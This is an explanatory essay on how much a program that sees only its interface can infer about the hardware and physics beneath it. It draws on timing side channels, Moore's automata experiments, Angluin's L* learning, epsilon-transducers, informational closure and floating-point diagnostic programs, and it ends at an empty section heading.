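# What an agent confined to its own interface can infer about the hardware and physics beneath it

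## Interfaces, layers and what counts as inferring what lies beneath

A computer program cannot directly observe the operating system, circuits or physics that carry out its work. It receives data, returns data and can usually find out how long its operations take. Several fields have separately encountered the question of how much an agent in this position can infer about what lies beneath it. Operating-system researchers wanted information that the system has no command for reporting. Security researchers found that delays can reveal secrets. Physicists face a version of the question too, since they also have only actions and observations to go on.

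A program reads a file by passing the operating system a file, a position and a number of bytes, and it gets back either the bytes or an error code. The reply doesn't indicate whether the bytes came from a magnetic disc, a memory chip or a machine in another building. But the program can also read a timer before and after the request. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2001), in *Information and Control in Gray-Box Systems*, did this on ordinary Unix systems, reading one byte at a time from various places in large files. The program always received the correct byte, but some reads took a few microseconds and others a few milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer. The operating system keeps copies of recently used file data in an area of memory called the file cache, so a byte that is already there need not come from the disc. The program could therefore use the timings to predict which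 parts of a file were in memory, even though most of the systems had no command that reported this.

### From the file to the electrons

The program is the top layer, a list of instructions that refer to files, numbers and memory addresses. Beneath it, the operating system shares the machine among many programs and turns a request for a file into commands for a particular device. The processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and the memory holds both the instructions and the data. Processor and memory circuits contain logic gates, each of which computes one basic function of ones and zeros, such as outputting a one only if both inputs are one. A gate consists of a few transistors, tiny switches that a voltage opens and closes. The lowest layer is physical law, which governs how electrons move through silicon.

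Each layer presents a simplified picture of what is going on to the layer above it. Deutsch (2002) points out in *It from Qubit* that a bit is a true-or-false variable to a programmer and a piece of hardware with two stable states to an engineer. Even the two states are a simplification. Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, strictly, no machine clicks from one definite state to another, because everything really moves continuously, but that it is convenient to treat machines as if they did.

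The list also makes the stack look more like a single column than it is. The essay *How Many Computers Are In Your Computer?* puts the number of programmable computers in a desktop or smartphone at 15 to several thousand. A disc drive, for example, typically has its own processor, which runs software that hides damaged sectors from the operating system. A program that infers something about the disc may therefore have learned how another computer presents the disc.

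### Interface, implementation and the gap between them

An agent's interface is the set of actions it can take and observations it can receive, together with the statistical relation between them. If the actions are a₁, a₂, … and the observations o₁, o₂, …, that relation is the probability

P(oₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, aₜ)

of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The implementation is whatever mechanism produces the behaviour at the interface. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, takes a device that has to count to a thousand: a ratchet wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc (1,080 notches) would do it, and so would ten electrical switches that represent binary digits (1,024 combinations). When no experiment at the interface can tell two implementations apart, they are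 behaviourally equivalent, a relation about which computer scientists have proved exact theorems.

IBM used this freedom in System/360, a family of six computers it announced in 1964. Its designers' paper, *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964), uses "architecture" to mean the attributes of a system as the programmer sees it, as distinct from its physical construction. The smallest model moved 8 bits at a time to and from its main store and the largest moved 64, and performance across the range differed by a factor of 50. A valid program would still run on any of the six that had the storage, devices and optional features it needed.

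The promise covered only programs whose logic did not "depend implicitly upon time of execution", so a program that counted how many additions it completed in a second could have told a small model from a large one. Amdahl and colleagues also did not require invalid programs, those that broke the rules of the manual, to give the same result on every model, so a program could have tested for differences by breaking the rules on purpose.

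In such a case, delay is a side channel, an observable effect of the implementation that the interface's specification does not mention. The interface is everything the agent can observe, which is often more than the specification, meaning what the manual lists. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, who use the older name "covert channel", give power consumption and dropped messages as further examples.

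To learn anything from a delay, the agent needs a clock, meaning any process it can read that advances independently of the operation it wants to time. This could be a hardware timer, or a second program that keeps running and adding one to a number in shared memory. A program can't time its own wait for the disc by counting its steps, because the count stops while the program waits.

An emulator is a machine or program that reproduces another machine's behaviour, which complicates every claim about what hardware lies beneath an interface. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine by following a table of what that machine does next from each state and input. An interrogator who questioned both could not tell them apart. He added that, "considerations of speed apart", this makes special-purpose machines unnecessary, a qualification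 close to the exception in IBM's promise. An emulator can also be faster than the original machine, as when IBM's Model 65 ran programs for the company's older 7090 faster than the 7090 had.

### Why a delay does not interpret itself

Finally, inference requires background knowledge, meaning the theories and lists of candidate devices that an agent brings to its data. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau distinguish black boxes from gray boxes by what users know about an operating system. Users of a black box know only the specification, so they can observe its outputs and predict future ones but cannot infer its internal state. If they also have some idea of how the system works behind the specification, it is a gray box.

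The file experiment required only a little prior knowledge of the system. The system keeps file data in memory and, when the memory is full, discards some of it to make room for new data. Systems also tend to keep or discard neighbouring parts of a file together, so one byte could represent a stretch of 5 megabytes. The program sorted the stretches by how long their probes took and read the quickest first. It therefore did not need to know in advance how long a slow probe would take, and the same method would work with faster discs or with a third kind of storage behind the disc. Someone who had never heard of a cache could have recorded the same times but would not have been able to explain the pattern.

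Background knowledge can also be wrong, and then a good measurement leads to a bad inference. TCP, the protocol that provides reliable delivery over the internet, treats a lost packet of data as a sign that the network is congested. On a wireless link, a packet may be lost because the radio connection is poor. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau note that the unmodified protocol therefore behaved badly on wireless networks, even though the signal, a missing acknowledgement, was the same on wired and wireless networks.

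### Detection, identification, estimation

The claim that a program "inferred the disc drive" could mean at least three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The first is detection, which means noticing that a layer exists. If reading times fall into two clusters a thousandfold apart, the program can infer that a slower store lies behind the fast one, but not that it has moving parts, since a distant server could also take milliseconds to reply.

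Identification means recovering the layer's structure. For a drive, the structure is its layout, meaning which blocks share a circular track and where one track ends and the next begins. A program can work this out by requesting pairs of blocks and looking for jumps in the delay, since the reading head takes time to move between tracks. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau cite earlier researchers who inferred the geometry of discs from carefully designed requests of this general kind. For software, Burnett, Bent and colleagues (2002), in *Exploiting Gray-Box Knowledge of Buffer-Cache Management*, built a tool called Dust that works out which rule an operating system uses to choose what to drop from its cache, for example whether it goes by how recently or how often a program used the data.

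Estimation means measuring the layer's parameters. Suppose a hard disk's platters turn 7,200 times a minute, so one turn takes 8.33 milliseconds. If a program reads a sector with all caches switched off and immediately requests it again, the sector has just passed the head and has to come all the way round. The second read finishes about 8.33 milliseconds after the first (or a multiple of that, if the request arrives too late), and the program can divide 60 seconds by the interval to get the speed in turns per minute.

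An agent doesn't have to go through these in order, and can sometimes estimate a quantity early with little effort. For example, it can find a processor's cycle time, the length of its basic tick, by taking the greatest common divisor of the times that different expressions take to execute. If three expressions took 6, 10 and 14 nanoseconds, the tick would be 2 nanoseconds, or possibly some fraction of that, which further measurements would reveal. The agent would then know the cycle time but almost nothing else about the circuit. Likewise, the interval of 8.33 milliseconds establishes a period, but the agent needs background knowledge about drives to conclude that something is rotating, and an emulator with a suitable built-in delay would produce the same interval.

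### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

So far the agent and the machine have been on opposite sides of the interface. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, uses two characters to explain what this picture leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life, and she is part of her own environment.

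The standard mathematical models describe agents like Alexei. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, the agent weighs all computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it could not be one of the things it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. An embedded agent, like Emmy, lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

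A program that times its file reads seems to be in Alexei's position but is actually in Emmy's, because its instructions and notes occupy the same memory whose contents it is trying to discover. Reading a byte that is not in the cache brings the surrounding page of data into the cache and may push another page out. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau call this the Heisenberg effect. If the program always probed the same positions, a second round would find all of those pages in memory and wrongly suggest that the whole file was there. They therefore had the program probe sparingly and choose a random position within each stretch of the file every time. This keeps the disturbance small but does not eliminate it. Physicists have given some precise answers to the further question of whether an agent's being part of the world sets limits that no such care can remove.

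### Two intuitions

People who think about this tend to start from one of two opposed intuitions. One is that layers leak, so a capable enough reasoner could work its way downwards. Its slogan comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who asserted in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". For instance, a program may go through a large table far faster row by row than column by column, because going by column causes many more page faults, which happen when data the program needs is not in memory and the system has to fetch it.

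Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls the law overly dogmatic and offers as a counterexample software for arithmetic on very large numbers, which behaves exactly the same however the processor multiplies. The answers are the same, but the time taken would presumably vary between processors, so a layer that hides the hardware in one observable can still reveal it in another.

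Simon supplies a more serious qualification. A bridge in normal use is a level surface, and we learn about its materials only when it is overloaded. A motor that has to reverse faster than it can reveals chiefly the internal parts that hold it back. If this is generally true, leaks mainly reveal the components that limit performance. Timing file reads is informative about the disc because the disc is the bottleneck, but it reveals almost nothing about components that cause no noticeable delay. Spolsky complained that programmers who meet a leak get stuck unless they have already learned how the lower layer works. He did not claim that they could work this out from the leak.

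The other intuition is that an interface hides everything except behaviour. Turing observed that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine was designed to be entirely mechanical, and concluded that the electricity in modern computers could have no theoretical importance. Deutsch goes further, arguing that if we and our world were software, we would have no means of understanding the physics of the hardware underneath. His reason is universality, which means that one universal computer can carry out any computation that another can. The laws of computation are therefore independent of the hardware, and nothing in the computation indicates which machine is running it.

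This is hard to dispute as a claim about computations, but whether it applies to a given agent depends on what else the agent can observe. Deutsch measures time inside a computation in computational steps, and an agent whose only clock is those steps would notice nothing if the host machine slowed down or paused for a year. The program with the file, however, has a timer that keeps running while the disc turns. Turing estimated that Babbage's engine would have been about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of his own day. A program could detect that difference only if it had an outside clock.

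## A sealed machine known only by its answers

An agent without an outside clock can learn only from the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Mathematicians can say exactly how much it can learn. Edward Moore began this work in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), where he considered what an experimenter could find out about a sealed box with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter feeds in one symbol at a time from a short list, and the box moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the symbol. Each state has a fixed output, which the experimenter can read. The experimenter can choose each input based on the outputs so far but can't open the box. Time inside the box passes only in steps, so there are no delays to measure.

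### Two boxes that no experiment can separate

Suppose a box has a lamp and two buttons, 0 and 1. A counter inside runs from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. Button 1 adds one to the count, button 0 does nothing, and the lamp is on when the count is odd. A second box has the same lamp and buttons but contains only a switch with two positions. Button 1 flips the switch, button 0 does nothing, and the lamp is on in one of the positions. If both boxes start with the lamp off, their lamps match after any sequence of presses, because each lamp is on exactly when the experimenter has pressed 1 an odd number of times. The two machines are therefore behaviourally equivalent, although one has four states and the other has two.

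Partition refinement is a mechanical way to discover this from the wiring diagram. It first groups the states by their output, which for the counter gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. It then checks, for each group and each button, whether all members of the group move to the same group. If they don't, it splits the group accordingly, and it repeats the check until nothing changes. Here button 1 takes both 0 and 2 into {1, 3}, and both 1 and 3 into {0, 2}, so there is nothing to split. Each group can become a single state, which gives the two-state switch. An experimenter with the four-state box could not learn from any sequence of button presses whether the count was 0 or 2, or even that there was a count.

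If someone rewires the lamp to come on only at 3, all four states become distinguishable. The groups are now {0, 1, 2} and {3}. Button 1 lights the lamp from 2 but not from 0 or 1, so 2 splits off. In the next round, button 1 takes 1 to 2 but takes 0 only to 1. States 1 and 2 are now in different groups, so 0 and 1 separate as well. The procedure also yields the experiments that distinguish the states. For example, pressing button 1 twice lights the lamp from 1 but not from 0.

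Moore proved that if every two of a machine's n states can be told apart by some experiment, then a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs is enough for each pair. If a round of refinement adds no groups, the next round has the same groups to check, so no later round will add any. There can be at most n groups, so at most n − 1 rounds can add one, and each round corresponds to one further input. (When the experimenter can read the lamp before pressing anything, as here, n − 2 inputs are enough.) The theorem assumes that the box is deterministic and that the experimenter knows its wiring but not its current state.

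Whether two machines are equivalent depends on what their outputs include. In 1959, Michael Rabin and Dana Scott simplified Moore's box to one that answers only yes or no to a whole sequence of inputs. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) discusses this model alongside an objection by the computer scientist Robin Milner. In a version of his example, a coin unlocks both the tea and coffee buttons on one drinks machine, but only one of them on another, and the customer can't control which. Both machines can complete the same sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee, so an experimenter who learns only which sequences are possible can't tell them apart. A customer who pays and finds the coffee button locked knows it is the second machine, but the experimenter's interface doesn't show locked buttons. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* attributes the experimenter's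 failure to the design of the boxes, which give only yes or no answers.

### An answer that costs another answer

So far every distinguishable difference has been open to experiment. Moore showed that this holds only for each difference taken on its own. His example is a machine with four states, here called A to D:

| State | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
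| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the experimenter has this table, finds the lamp off and wants to know whether the machine is in A, B or C. Button 0 distinguishes A from B, because the lamp comes on from A and stays off from B. Button 1 distinguishes A from C. But whichever button the experimenter presses first prevents the other test. Button 0 takes both A and C to D, so no later experiment can reveal which of them it was. Button 1 takes both A and B to C, so those two can no longer be distinguished either. If the machine started in A, the experimenter can rule out B or C, but never both.

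The experimenter loses only knowledge of the past. After button 0, the lamp is on if the machine is in D and off if it is in A, so the experimenter knows the present state exactly and can predict every later output. Moore proved that, given the table of any machine whose states are all distinguishable, an experimenter can always find out which state the machine has ended up in, though not always where it began.

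Svozil recounts in *Computational universes* that Moore was trying to model complementarity, the feature of quantum mechanics whereby an observer cannot measure certain pairs of quantities precisely at once. Svozil gives a simpler machine with the same property. It has three states, and the experimenter guesses which one it is in. The machine outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, then moves to the guessed state. A wrong guess therefore rules out one state and erases the difference between the other two.

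The effect disappears if there are several identical boxes in the same state. With Svozil's machine, two are enough, because the experimenter can guess 1 on one and 2 on the other. Moore therefore treated experiments on a single box separately from experiments on many copies. Svozil argues that physicists are in the single-box position, since they can't obtain an identical copy of a photon in a nonclassical state. Making the machine reversible wouldn't help an experimenter inside the same reversible world, because restoring the original state would erase all the information gathered so far. He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. No finite machine of this kind can reproduce quantum contextuality, which means roughly that the result of a measurement can depend on which other measurements accompany it. Moore's box shows that a definite, mechanical fact can be impossible to discover by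 experiment, but the box isn't quantum mechanical.

### When the wiring is unknown

A program doesn't start with a wiring diagram of the machine it runs on, and Moore proved that, without some limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can supply one. Suppose an experimenter has pressed a box's buttons a thousand times, and a two-state switch accounts for everything its lamp did. A box with the same switch and a counter that reverses the lamp from press 1,001 onwards would have produced the same record. The same construction defeats any experiment, however long, because the counter can always be set to a higher number. Testing many copies of the box doesn't help either, since the counter can be set to reverse the lamp only after the longest run.

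An experimenter would bet on the switch because of background knowledge, either a preference for simple machines or some idea of what people put into boxes. If that knowledge includes a limit on the number of states, the theorem no longer applies. There are only 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in a table with four states, two buttons and a lamp, and the experimenter can start eliminating them. Moore showed that elimination always succeeds if the machine has no redundant states and can get from any state to any other.

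It may take far too long, though. A box with one kilobyte of memory has up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Even a box with a short description can require a long experiment. One example is a combination lock whose lamp comes on only if the experimenter, starting afresh, enters the right sequence of 20 zeros and ones. The lock needs just 22 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for having made a mistake. But all wrong sequences look alike, so the experimenter may have to try over a million. At one sequence a second, this would take up to twelve days, and a lock with 40 digits would take up to 35,000 years.

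### Learning the wiring with a teacher

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gets around the difficulty by giving the learner a teacher. In her algorithm, L*, the learner asks two kinds of question. A membership query is an ordinary experiment in which the learner returns the box to its starting state, enters a sequence and sees whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the wiring to the teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

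The learner keeps a table in which each row is a sequence that brings the box to some state and each column is a test to run from that state. Each entry records whether the lamp is on after the test. The learner provisionally treats two rows with the same entries as the same state. One example is the counter that starts at 0 and turns its lamp on only at 3.

At first the table has one row, for pressing nothing, and one column, for adding no test. The lamp is off. The learner also tries each row with one further press and finds that the lamp is off after either 0 or 1. Both results match the existing row, so the table is "closed", meaning every press leads to a state already on the list. If a result had matched no row, the learner would have added it as a new row. The learner guesses that the box has a single state and that its lamp never comes on.

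The teacher replies with the sequence 1, 1, 1. The learner adds this sequence as a row, along with its beginnings 1 and 1, 1. Now there is a contradiction. The lamp is off after nothing, after 1 and after 1, 1, so these three rows look like the same state, but one further press of 1 turns it on only in the last case. Two visits to one state can't have different futures, so the learner adds "then 1" as a column, which separates 1, 1 from the others. The first two rows still look alike, but a press of 1 now leads from them to rows that differ. This calls for another column, "then 1, 1". The result is:

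| Sequence | No test | then 1 | then 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | off | off | off |
| 1 | off | off | on |
| 1, 1 | off | on | off |
| 1, 1, 1 | on | off | off |

All four rows differ, and every further press leads back to one of them. For example, four presses of 1 give the same entries as no presses. The learner reads off a four-state machine from the table, and the teacher confirms it. The full table, including the rows with one further press, has 27 entries, which the learner can fill in with 19 different sequences. The columns are the experiments that partition refinement would have produced, but the learner found them without seeing the wiring.

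Angluin proved that L* always finishes with the smallest correct machine. The learner recognises at least one more state after each wrong guess, so it makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses if the smallest machine has n states. The number of experiments grows only polynomially with n and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample. L* learns even the combination lock easily, because the first counterexample has to be the combination.

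This also indicates why a real experimenter can't use the equivalence query, since answering it takes someone who already knows what is in the box. Experiments can't replace that teacher. Confirming a guess with certainty would require ruling out the impostor whose answer differs on press 1,001, and Moore showed that this is impossible without a limit on the number of states.

Angluin suggested random tests as a substitute. If a guess is wrong on at least 1 per cent of the sequences that some random source produces, the probability that it passes 460 independent tests is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰, which is just under 1 per cent. An experimenter can therefore be fairly confident that a guess that passes is approximately right for sequences from that source. Random tests would almost certainly fail to distinguish a lock with a random 20-digit combination from a box whose lamp never comes on. Treating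 the lock as such a box may be reasonable in practice, unless someone who knows the combination uses it.

L* also assumes a reset and a box that responds the same way every time. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later removed the need for a reset by using input sequences whose outputs reveal which state the box has reached, as in Moore's result about the present state. Their method still needed a teacher to supply counterexamples. If a lamp were wrong once in a thousand presses, the basic algorithm would add states that don't exist to account for the errors.

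### Noisy worlds and the best possible predictor

Most environments are partly random. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) develop a general theory of such environments in *AI in a vat*, to help people test AI systems in simulation before releasing them. A simulation needs less computation if it leaves out everything that cannot affect the system under test, so they needed to know what can affect it.

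Their interface is the same relation between actions and observations as before, written for whole sequences of outcomes y and actions a: p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …). In the ordinary case later actions can't affect earlier outcomes. A world model is a candidate mechanism for producing these probabilities. It has a hidden state sₜ that includes everything about the past that bears on the present outcome, so that

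p(yₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

Every interface has at least one world model, and usually many. One that always works treats the hidden state as a complete record of past actions and outcomes, with a rule for generating the next entry. This is absurd as an account of hardware, but no experiment at the interface could refute it. Rosas and colleagues compare the model to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

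A simple example is a box that contains one coin and tosses it whenever the agent presses a button. The coin may be a fair one, a copper one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, or a silver one with the same bias. The agent sees only heads or tails, and starts by giving these possibilities probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. After one head, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the fair coin to about 38 per cent and raises copper and silver to about 31 per cent each. With more tosses the agent will become nearly certain whether the coin is fair. But copper and silver give every sequence of tosses the same probability, so an agent that starts out favouring copper over silver by three to one will keep those odds however many tosses it sees.

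The agent may have good reason to favour copper, for instance if it knows that silver coins are rare, but this reason comes from its background knowledge. The agent does not need to know the metal for anything it does at the interface, because the two hypotheses predict the same results for every plan of action.

The ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer), which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced in 2015, is a systematic way of discarding such distinctions. Two histories h and h′ belong together if they lead to the same predictions whatever the agent does next:

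h ~ h′ when p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions), for all future outcomes and actions.

Each group of histories is one state of the ε-transducer. With the coin, the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a state is a number of heads and a number of tails. Ten tosses can happen in 1,024 ways but lead to only 11 states. This is the same idea as merging the counter's states 0 and 2, with histories in place of states and probabilities in place of a lamp.

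Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest world model that contains only information from the past, and that it is unique apart from the names of its states. They also prove that merging all the states that behave alike in any other model of this predictive kind produces the ε-transducer. A predictor that does as well as the data allow must distinguish any two histories that call for different predictions, so its beliefs must make at least the distinctions the ε-transducer makes. Any extra distinctions never affect a prediction, and merging removes them. So the agent that thinks about copper and silver and the agent that has only ever considered "fair" and "biased" end up with the same ε-transducer.

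A more intelligent agent may choose more informative actions, need fewer data or notice a pattern that others miss. But intelligence doesn't help an agent distinguish hypotheses that assign the same probability to everything it could ever see. Rosas and colleagues conclude that one could in principle build a compressed world that an agent can't distinguish from a full simulation, "irrespectively of how smart or powerful it may be". The theorem assumes exact probabilities, which an agent with finite data can only approximate, so real agents may fall short of the limit it sets.

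Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards but can see only the colour of the top one. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck. The deck has 13! possible arrangements, about 6.2 billion, but only 1,716 colour patterns if six of the cards are red. Nothing the robot does can reveal the suits or the numbers. They say the robot only needs to remember how many cards of each colour it has seen since the last shuffle. Strictly, it also has to remember their order, because cards moved to the back eventually return to the top, but this doesn't affect their point.

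The robot also has a version of Moore's problem with inferring the past. A model of this kind can run backwards only if the previous state depends on nothing in the record except the next state and the action between them. A robot that only moved cards between the top and the back of the deck would satisfy this condition, but one that can also shuffle does not.

The ε-transducer describes what an observer can know about the box, and the mechanism inside may have far fewer states. The box with the coin needs only two, fair and biased, but its ε-transducer has a state for every possible number of heads and tails. Rosas and colleagues show that using "quasi-probabilities", some of which are negative, can sometimes reduce the number of states still further. Such a model gives correct predictions, but nobody could run it step by step as a random process. An agent that chooses the simplest implementation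 therefore has to specify what it means by simple, and it can't determine that from the interface. Whether implementations that agree on everything observable differ in any fact worth knowing is a philosophical question.

### Levels that predict themselves

It would be useful to know when one layer of a computer gives its occupants no reason to look beneath it. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, supply a criterion. Let X be the detailed process, for example everything that happens in the circuits, and let Z be a coarser description of it, such as the values of a program's variables. Z is informationally closed when

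I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length. Here I is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing tells an observer about another. The equation means that an observer who knows the history of Z can predict its future as well as one who also knows every detail of X. A computer that executes the command c = a + b is their example. The new value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors are irrelevant.

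The counter can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose it now runs by itself, and at each tick moves on with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. If the lamp shows whether the count is odd, it changes with probability 0.9 at every tick, whatever the count. Seeing either the lamp or the count therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about the lamp's next state, so the lamp is informationally closed. If the lamp comes on only at 3, it is not informationally closed. An observer who has watched only the lamp, and saw it on and then dark for three ticks, should give a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, that it will come on next. Someone who can see the count knows that the probability is 0.9 if the count is 2 and zero otherwise.

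Closure in this sense is about prediction, but Rosas and colleagues prove that it coincides with a form of causal closure. They group the histories of X by what they imply for the future of Z, do the same with the histories of Z alone, and call Z causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one. McKenzie (2025) explains in *Emergence*, a survey mainly for physicists, that in practice this means changing a program's code reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons are doing. However, the result guarantees what would happen under intervention only if X is fully observed. Otherwise, the causal reading is a best guess. A program has no access to X, so it can't use this test to establish that its own level is closed, and someone with access to the circuits would have to do that.

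Closure is also easier to achieve than the comparison with software suggests. A stream of pure noise alongside some other process satisfies the definition, because nothing at any level predicts the noise. McKenzie defines emergence as the appearance of properties that the parts lack, and says it isn't clear to him how the various kinds of closure relate to novelty in this sense.

For an agent inside the upper level, closure means that knowing the current state of the layer below wouldn't help predict the agent's future any better than its own history does. The agent may still be able to learn something about that layer, because closure hides the layer's laws less thoroughly than its state. McKenzie gives fluid dynamics as an example of informational closure, and one can predict the flow of water or honey without following the molecules. But honey is much more viscous than water because its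 molecules are different, so measuring viscosity gives evidence about molecules to someone with a theory connecting the two.

Where closure fails, an agent may also be able to infer the state of the lower layer. The program that timed its file reads is an example. Anyone who could see the contents of the file cache would have predicted the next delay better than the program could from its own records, and the program exploited this difference.

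### Putting a clock beside the box

These results all assume that the list of outputs is complete. Moore's equivalent boxes are equivalent if the experimenter sees only the lamp, L* recovers only the machine that produces the outputs in its table, and the ε-transducer sets a limit for a particular set of outcomes. Real machines often break this assumption because they have side channels, such as delay, which the theorems leave out, as did IBM's promise for System/360.

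The theorems still hold when the experimenter acquires a clock, but they apply to a larger interface, in which each output is a lamp and a delay. Researchers have run L* in this way on the caches of real processors. In the example from the beginning, suppose the four-state counter stores its count as two binary digits, and the second digit can flip only after the first. Going from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3 flips one digit, but going from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 0 flips both and takes slightly longer. The two-state switch always takes the same time. An experimenter with a good enough clock can therefore tell the two boxes apart, even though their lamps always agree.

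But an observer with a clock still can't determine the count. The delays from 0 and 2 are the same, and so are the delays from 1 and 3, so partition refinement gives the same two groups as before. The delays also don't prove that there is a counter inside. The slow steps are the ones on which the lamp goes off, so a two-state switch that paused briefly before turning off its lamp would match the counter in both its lamp and its delays.

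## Number formats and adding circuits inferred from rounding errors

Even without a clock, a program can learn a good deal about a real computer from sums that come out wrong. A computer usually stores each number in a fixed number of digits, so some results don't fit. Engineers have handled these results in different ways, and a program can choose sums whose answers depend on the method used.

### Adding up the powers of two

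*HAKMEM* (Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, 1972), a collection of programming tricks and mathematical curiosities from MIT, includes an early test of this kind. In item 154, Bill Gosper tries to dispel the "myth" that a programming language can be independent of the machine it runs on. He proposes adding the powers of two, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, and observing the result.

Suppose a program adds successive powers of two, starting from 1, on a machine that stores whole numbers in eight binary digits and uses two's complement, the usual system today for negative numbers. The leftmost digit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The total goes 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127. The next power should be 128, but on this machine 10000000 means −128, so the total becomes 127 − 128 = −1. Doubling 10000000 pushes its only 1 off the left-hand end and leaves zero, so all later powers are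 zero and the total stays at −1.

Other ways of storing numbers lead to other sequences:

| Number system | Running total |
|---|---|
| Two's complement, 8 bits | 1, 3, 7, … 127, then −1 for ever |
| Sign and magnitude, 8 bits | 1, 3, 7, … 127, then 127 for ever |
| Ones' complement, 8 bits | 1, 3, 7, … 127, −0, then again from 1 |
| Two decimal digits | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 27, … returning to 3 every 20 steps but never to 1 |
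| Whole numbers of any length | grows until the memory is full |

Ones' complement hardware adds a carry from the left-hand end back in at the right, which is why the third sequence starts again. A machine that stops with an error message shows that it can detect overflow.

The pattern identifies the number system, and the number of steps before the pattern breaks gives the length of a stored number. But the program needs a list of number systems to compare the pattern with, and the pattern may reflect a layer of software rather than the processor. In Python, for example, the total grows until memory is full, whatever the processor, because Python's own software does the arithmetic.

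Gosper then applied the test to algebra. Let X be the sum of all the powers of two, which in binary is an endless row of ones, …1111. Then X + X is …1110, which is X − 1, so X must be −1. He concluded that the universe is a two's-complement machine. The joke depends on inferring from the rules of an arithmetic that a machine carries them out, and the test doesn't support that inference.

### Finding the radix

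Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits multiplied by a power of a base, called the radix. The radix is now almost always 2, but IBM's System/360 used 16 and other machines have used 10. In 1972 Michael Malcolm published a way for a program to find the radix by calculation alone.

The program sets A to 2 and keeps doubling it until A + 1 equals A, which cannot happen in exact arithmetic. Double precision, the 64-bit format that most programs use, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but just above that only every second one. When A reaches 2⁵³, A + 1 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to A. The program then looks for the smallest whole number that changes A when added to it. That number is 2, so the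 radix is 2. The doubling stopped at 2⁵³, so the format keeps 53 significant digits.

This works for other radices because the doubling always stops where neighbouring numbers are exactly one radix apart. A machine with three decimal digits would go from 512 to 1,020 (1,024 rounded) and stop there, since 1,021 rounds to 1,020. If the machine rounds to the nearest number, adding 6 to A already gives the next number, 1,030, so the program also has to check how far A moved. Boldo, in *Malcolm algorithm to determine the radix*, gives a version that increases B until (A + B) − A equals B, which here would happen at 10. She also proves that in double precision the program always stops and returns 2.

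*A Paranoid Program to Diagnose Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Kahan, 1983) goes much further, with a program usually known as Paranoia. Kahan led the design of IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that most processors now follow. Paranoia first checks that 32 − 27 − 4 − 1 is 0 and that 240 / 3 is 80, because errors in such simple arithmetic could confound every later diagnosis. After finding the radix and precision, it tests whether the machine carries an extra "guard" digit during multiplication, division and subtraction, whether it rounds or chops, and how it handles numbers too small or too large to store. It can also detect when some intermediate results have more digits than others, which the compiler may cause. The program also allows for early Wang machines that stored the logarithms of numbers, and reports their radix as 1.

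One of Paranoia's tests takes the square root of roughly the largest number the machine can hold. In double-precision BASIC on the IBM PC, this displayed "Overflow" and disabled the keyboard. The program therefore skips the calculation and prints a warning if it has found a radix of 2, a precision of 56 digits and two particular oddities in the handling of zero and underflow. This effectively identifies the IBM PC and its BASIC by their arithmetic, although any other system with those four properties would get the same warning.

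### Probing a tensor core

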